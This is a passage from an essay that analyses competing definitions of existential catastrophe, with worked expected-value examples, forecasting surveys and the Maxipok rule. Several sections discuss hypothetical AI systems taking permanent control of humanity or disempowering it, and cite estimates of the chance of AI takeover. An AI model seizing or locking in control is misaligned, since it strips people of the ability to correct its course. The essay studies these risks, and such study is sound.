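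These objections weaken the argument for preventing extinction, but they don't count against the definition. Rozendal directs the criticism at the premise that our ability to recognize value and steer has great option value. It seems to fit the next premise better, that preventing extinction preserves this ability. People can survive and still lose it, as they would under an unbreakable tyranny. The definition already counts such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe, because its subjects have lost the ability to change course. Bostrom concluded that we must prevent *any* existential catastrophe, which on this definition includes the futures critics fear in which people survive.

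A reader of the 2023 post similarly complained that its title might lead people to remember it as an attack on preserving options in general. Neither the post's author nor Gloor recommends letting humanity die out. Both conclude that, in practice, some of the effort should go into improving what happens if humanity survives.

The following table combines Rozendal's two requirements with a version of the definition that asks only about ability.

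| Can people change course? | Would they want to if the future looked bad? | Does survival have option value? | Has humanity lost its ability to steer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Some, though the future is probably good anyway | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | Yes |

The second row is a problem for the definition because people there still have the ability to change a bad future but don't want to. Bostrom's condition about uncorrupted values would cover many of these cases, but it is the most openly evaluative of the four conditions.

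### Bad futures that people choose

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes how a ruler might end up in that second row. A dictator could learn what is morally valuable and not care. Or, if learning it would be enough to change anyone's motives, the dictator could deliberately avoid finding out. Under the definition, there is still something to object to in this case, since everyone else lost their say when the dictator took over. There is less to object to if a whole population behaves the same way.

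Suppose a genie, an image borrowed from Bostrom, offers humanity one wish, which it will grant exactly as people mean it and which nobody can ever take back. People debate the offer freely for ten thousand years, then wish for a world of unbroken contentment in which nobody is ever curious, ambitious or in love. Once the wish is granted, nobody can reconsider it, so humanity has lost its ability to change course. Taken literally, the definition classes this as an existential catastrophe, but it would class an excellent wish the same way. The definition could make an exception for people who give up the ability after reflecting properly, but that would exempt the bad wish as well.

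Ord calls a terrible future that most people want a "desired dystopia". His examples include a world where people renounce all technological progress and one where they replace themselves, without realizing how much is lost, with machines that can't feel. The definition would cover such a world if people drifted into it, or chose it in ignorance and couldn't go back, but not if they had chosen it after a long and honest inquiry.

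Whether that omission is a fault depends on what makes a future good. Some philosophers think that what is good for us to pursue just is whatever we would endorse after ideal reflection. On that view, a future chosen after ideal reflection can't be bad, so the definition leaves out nothing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly judge futures by the preferences we would have after reflecting. Other philosophers think moral truths don't depend on anyone's endorsement, so even the most careful inquiry could get them wrong. They have reason to count the genie's bad wish as a catastrophe, which a definition based on reflection doesn't allow.

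The value of being able to reflect may also depend on who is reflecting. In a comment on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, one reader said that keeping options open works best when the options are one's own, and that humanity might well choose the opposite of what the reader would. The reader imagined AI systems that want only to fill the universe with paperclips but first hold a Long Reflection on whether to make them green or blue. These systems would meet a fairly demanding standard of careful thought, but their reflection would not reassure anyone else.

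The same reader listed reasons thoughtful humans might accept terrible suffering. They might think it was justified by enormous happiness elsewhere, believe strongly in retribution, or value free will so highly that they refused to prevent people from harming each other. Gloor describes a future with an astronomical population in which 99 per cent of individuals are very well off and 1 per cent suffer greatly. In a population of a trillion, 10 billion people would be suffering, more than are alive today. People who give great weight to creating happiness might think this future well worth having, but Gloor counts it as an s-risk, a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything Earth has seen.

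Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, also counts such mixed outcomes as disasters, for a reason that doesn't depend on adding up happiness and suffering. It seems right to drive a badly injured person to hospital a little faster than usual, even though this slightly increases the danger to pedestrians, but wrong to put them in the same danger only to make someone's pleasure more intense. By the same reasoning, the happiness of the 99 per cent may not justify exposing anyone to extreme suffering without their consent. Knutsson acknowledges that "disaster" and "risk" are value-laden terms, so anyone who uses them has to decide what is very bad.

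A society could hear this argument, discuss it for centuries and reject it. Under the definition, this would not be an existential catastrophe, because the society could still reflect and change course. But the definition would apply if people fixed their values too early. Gloor gives the example of building an AI with a notion of suffering that ignores insect-like digital minds, which we might have come to care about after thinking harder. If nobody could correct the AI afterwards, humanity would have lost the ability to act on what it later learned. That would count as an existential catastrophe, although the digital minds might suffer just as much in both cases.

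### Good futures that nobody can steer

The definition can also count a future as an existential catastrophe when it is not one. Suppose humanity lets machines run the world and, because of a design mistake, nobody can ever change their instructions. By luck, the instructions are good. The machines keep the peace, grow the food, treat the sick and leave people alone. People can still argue about philosophy, but no conclusion they reach can change how the world is run. Humanity has permanently lost its ability to change course, so the definition puts this world in the same category as a tyranny.

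Many people would regret the loss because they value self-government for its own sake. That is a value judgement, and someone who cares only about how well lives go needn't share it. Ben might have few objections if the machines treated everyone fairly and used the planet's resources sustainably.

A defender could reply that nobody should count on such luck, because the machines might fail to deal with some new danger or might be doing a grave wrong that no one has noticed yet. These are good reasons not to hand over control in real life. They are also reasons for thinking that a world nobody can steer will probably turn out badly, which makes the ability to steer valuable mainly as protection against bad outcomes. Its value then depends on how likely those outcomes are.

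In the project example, let p be the probability that the future is bad, instead of fixing it at one half. The ability to stop a bad future is then worth 100 × p × q. If p is 50 per cent and q is 0.9, losing that ability lowers the expected value of the future from 45 to 0. If p is 1 per cent and q is still 0.9, losing it lowers the expected value only from 98.9 to 98. People lose the same power over their future in both cases, but someone who measures catastrophes by lost value would call only the first loss existential. To decide which case they were in, Ada and Ben would have to say how likely the future was to be bad, and they don't agree on what a bad future is.

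## What changes when the definition changes

### What the public hears

As Cremer and Kemp complain, the press often presents Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as the chance of human extinction. This mistake could affect how people respond to the risk. A government that expected extinction might build deep shelters and stock them with food. These would not stop a dictator from taking permanent control, and a dictator who owned the shelters might be even harder to remove.

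Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the definitions they compare agree much of the time, though they prefer a broader definition for unusual cases. They advise people to say "extinction risk" whenever that term will do, because everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon. Convergence Analysis gives the same advice, and also warns that people sometimes say "existential risk" when they mean a disaster that would do enormous harm but leave most of humanity's potential intact.

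Specialists are often no clearer. Swoboda and colleagues cite an article by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in which "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" seem to be synonyms. They also note that Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* never defines "existential risk", though it discusses scenarios in which AI disempowers humanity and people eventually die out.

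Public surveys on existential risk tend to use the narrow meaning and ask only about extinction. Rethink Priorities (2024) studied British views of existential risks by asking 1,452 adults to list three likely causes of "the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years", so someone who mainly feared a permanent dictatorship had no reason to mention it. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a report on a survey of 300 people, also measures awareness of existential risk with a question about extinction, and describes the method as rough. Such surveys can show what people think might cause extinction, but not what they understand by "existential risk".

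### How far the estimates move

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about extinction, meaning a population below 5,000, and about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about both outcomes. But someone who saw only the experts' figure for extinction and the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe, both labelled "risk", would conclude the opposite. Past accuracy doesn't give much reason to prefer either group's numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups were about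 equally accurate overall.

Neither column gives the chance of an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. The first includes disasters from which humanity would fully recover, and both leave out a nearly bloodless coup that nobody could ever reverse. Cremer and Kemp say that every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but this is false if a global catastrophe has to kill a tenth of humanity. The chance of an existential catastrophe could therefore be higher than either figure or between them.

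A newer survey has the same gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress was slow up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it was rapid. If progress was rapid, the median expert also saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That forecast comes closer to the fear of permanent tyranny, but it doesn't cover whether those countries could ever become democratic again.

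Other surveys combine extinction and loss of control in a single question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, who estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. People at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version, and their mean was 50.5 per cent. A higher figure isn't surprising, since the audience was self-selected and the wording slightly different. But we can't tell from the figures whether the audience thought extinction was more likely than the researchers did, or disempowerment, or both.

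The second half of such a question is easily left out when the answers are reported. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that published estimates of "doom" may refer to existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, but also reports that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4 per cent within 100 years. This figure seems likely to come from the same survey, in which case the researchers were probably estimating the chance of extinction or disempowerment, not just extinction.

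*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* shows how differently people can read a combined question. In February 2026, before a small conference on existential risk, 59 attendees answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Their median answer was 25 per cent. These were people who already took the risk seriously, so the figure says little about expert opinion in general. Their comments are more useful here:

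- One put extinction itself below 10 per cent, but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.
- Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.
- A third found disempowerment hard to define, and wondered how far most of us control how we spend our time even today.

Two attendees could therefore have given different answers even though they expected the same future, or the same answer even though they expected very different ones.

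In a discussion below the survey results, a commenter who posts as Buck puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 per cent. Buck mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction. Together, these estimates imply an existential risk from AI takeover of about 35 per cent if permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe, but about 9 per cent (25 per cent of 35 per cent) if only extinction does.

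Even Greenblatt's figure depends on a careful definition of extinction. The definition allows 300 years after the takeover for the last human to die. It doesn't count people as dead if they consented to become digital minds, and it excludes cases where humanity makes an informed decision to come to an end. These exceptions deal sensibly with peaceful endings, but someone has to judge whether the decision was informed.

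### A policy that prevents extinction and makes the future worse

Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule using a case called Strong World Government, in which a government removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction but locks in more authoritarian control and makes the future 5 per cent worse.

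The paper divides a policy's effect on expected value into two parts. In slightly different notation, the change in expected value is

(P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

where

- P₁ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe with the policy, and P₀ is the probability without it;
- V₁ is the expected value of the future with the policy, provided that no existential catastrophe happens, and V₀ is the same without it;
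- a future after an existential catastrophe is worth 0.

The first part is the policy's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the odds of catastrophe. The second is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe. If the future without the government is worth 1 when all goes well, then

- existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

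The total is −0.04, so forming the government is a mistake. Under maxipok, it should still be formed, because the rule depends only on the probability of catastrophe. The government would be worth forming if it removed an extinction risk greater than 5 per cent.

This calculation treats extinction as an existential catastrophe and the government's permanent control as something milder. Suppose we instead count every lock-in as an existential catastrophe. The government then makes a catastrophe certain, so P₁ is 0 and the existential impact is −0.99. The formula assumes that a future after a catastrophe is worth nothing, but this one is worth 0.95, so the formula's total of −0.99 is far too low. Adding the 0.95 back gives −0.04 again. Redefining the term changes the part that counts under Maxipok from +0.01 to −0.99, even though the policy is exactly as good as before.

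If every lock-in counts as a catastrophe, Maxipok now rules out forming the government. That is the right result here, but it would be the same however great the danger. If the risk of extinction without the government were 90 per cent, forming it would raise the expected value of the future from 0.10 to 0.95, and Maxipok would still rule it out.

Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad. The exact threshold in a definition would then matter less, because few futures would fall near it. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to doubt that futures divide this way, including the possibility that different groups will control different parts of space. Suppose groups that use their resources superbly hold 40 per cent of the star systems, and the rest produce nothing of value. The future is then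 worth 40 per cent of what it could have been. If the best future had been nearly certain before this division, the division would remove about 60 per cent of expected value. That would be an existential catastrophe if the definition requires a loss of at least 50 per cent, but not if it requires at least 90 per cent. Greaves considers both thresholds reasonable.

### What each definition counts

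The Strong World Government case specifies how much worse the future would be, but not what the government does. The definitions that avoid mentioning value need to know that, and how long it lasts. Consider three versions:

- **Temporary:** the government monitors laboratories and travel, and dissolves after a century.
- **Permanent but open:** nobody can ever repeal the monitoring, but people can publish, argue and vote about everything else.
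- **Permanent and closed:** nobody can ever repeal the monitoring, and the government punishes anyone who criticizes it or its official values.

The table shows whether forming each government would be an existential catastrophe.

| Definition | Temporary | Permanent but open | Permanent and closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No |
| Permanent loss of industry | No | No | No |
| Any permanent institution | No | Yes | Yes |
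| Large loss of open futures | Probably not | Depends how we divide up futures | Probably |
| Permanent loss of the ability to reflect and change course | No | Unclear | Yes |

Definitions based on extinction or industrial recovery don't distinguish between the three governments. Someone who used either to choose policies would support all three, since each government removes a 1 per cent risk and adds none that counts under the definition. A definition that counts lock-ins distinguishes the temporary government from the permanent ones, but not the open government from the closed one.

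The definition based on reflection separates all three, though the open government is a hard case. Its people can change almost anything, but they can't end the monitoring, even if they conclude after two centuries that it was a terrible mistake. If any permanent limit on changing course counts as an existential catastrophe, so does an unrepealable ban on slavery. If only a severe limit counts, someone has to judge how much the power to repeal the monitoring matters compared with the powers people keep. Ada might think it matters a great deal, because the monitoring of laboratories could prevent the research needed to create richer kinds of minds, while Ben might hardly miss that power.

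Permanence also affects whether the policy is worthwhile. Let s be the chance that the government's control becomes permanent, and suppose that humanity's future is so long that a century of control takes away almost none of its value. The expected value of forming the government is then about 1 − 0.05s, compared with 0.99 for refusing. Forming it is better only if s is below 20 per cent, which means people need to be more than 80 per cent confident that the government will keep its promise to dissolve after a century.

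*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests adding reauthorization clauses to major international laws, so that the laws would lapse unless countries renewed them. These clauses would help keep s low if countries could really refuse to renew. Free debate would probably help too, because people who can criticize the monitoring are more likely to notice when it is no longer needed.

It is harder to believe that a closed government would make the future only 5 per cent worse. Someone who expects moral progress to improve the future greatly might put the loss at 60 per cent, because the government would end that progress, while someone who thinks the government's official values are already correct might put it at zero. Under the reflection-based definition, both would have to classify the closed government as an existential catastrophe, but they would still disagree about whether to accept it to remove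 a 30 per cent risk of extinction.

### Using several terms

Researchers could report several outcomes under separate names instead of choosing one definition. Convergence Analysis distinguishes extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe, and adds "non-existential trajectory changes", which permanently destroy some, but not the vast majority, of humanity's potential. A world government that makes the future 5 per cent worse belongs in this category. Convergence Analysis stresses that "non-existential" doesn't mean unimportant, and in this case the non-existential loss is five times the existential gain.

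Sienicki and Sienicki similarly give each of their three endpoints its own probability, and point out that permanent disempowerment need not begin with a sudden disaster. A report on the closed world government could then say that it removed a 1 per cent risk of extinction but made permanent disempowerment almost certain. Officials would see this trade-off, which they could miss if they were given only a single figure for existential risk.

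Separate figures are harder to add up, because one disaster can lead to another. Suppose AI systems have an 8 per cent chance of taking permanent control, and a quarter of those takeovers end in extinction. Suppose also that extinction from other causes and irreversible collapse each have a 1 per cent chance, and that neither overlaps with the other or with a takeover. A report would list disempowerment at 8 per cent, extinction at 3 per cent and collapse at 1 per cent. These add up to 12 per cent, but the chance that at least one happens is 10 per cent.

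Officials also can't choose a policy from separate figures alone. To decide whether removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is worth a 5 per cent risk of disempowerment, they have to compare how bad the two outcomes are. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes the category of "grand challenges", which is broad enough to include both. These are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. Bioterrorism and the world government would both easily qualify. But the threshold is a quantity of value, so Ada and Ben would draw up different lists of grand challenges.

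Cremer and Kemp doubt that researchers know enough to classify particular disasters correctly. They point out that economists struggle to forecast GDP even a year ahead, and that nobody knows whether a single global catastrophe would change humanity's long-term course. Bostrom's approach gives comparatively little priority to disasters from which humanity would recover. If researchers wrongly classed a worldwide famine as recoverable, people who followed that approach might spend too little on preventing it.

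Additional terms also take longer to explain. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend "extinction risk" partly because it needs no explanation, but "non-existential trajectory change" does need one.
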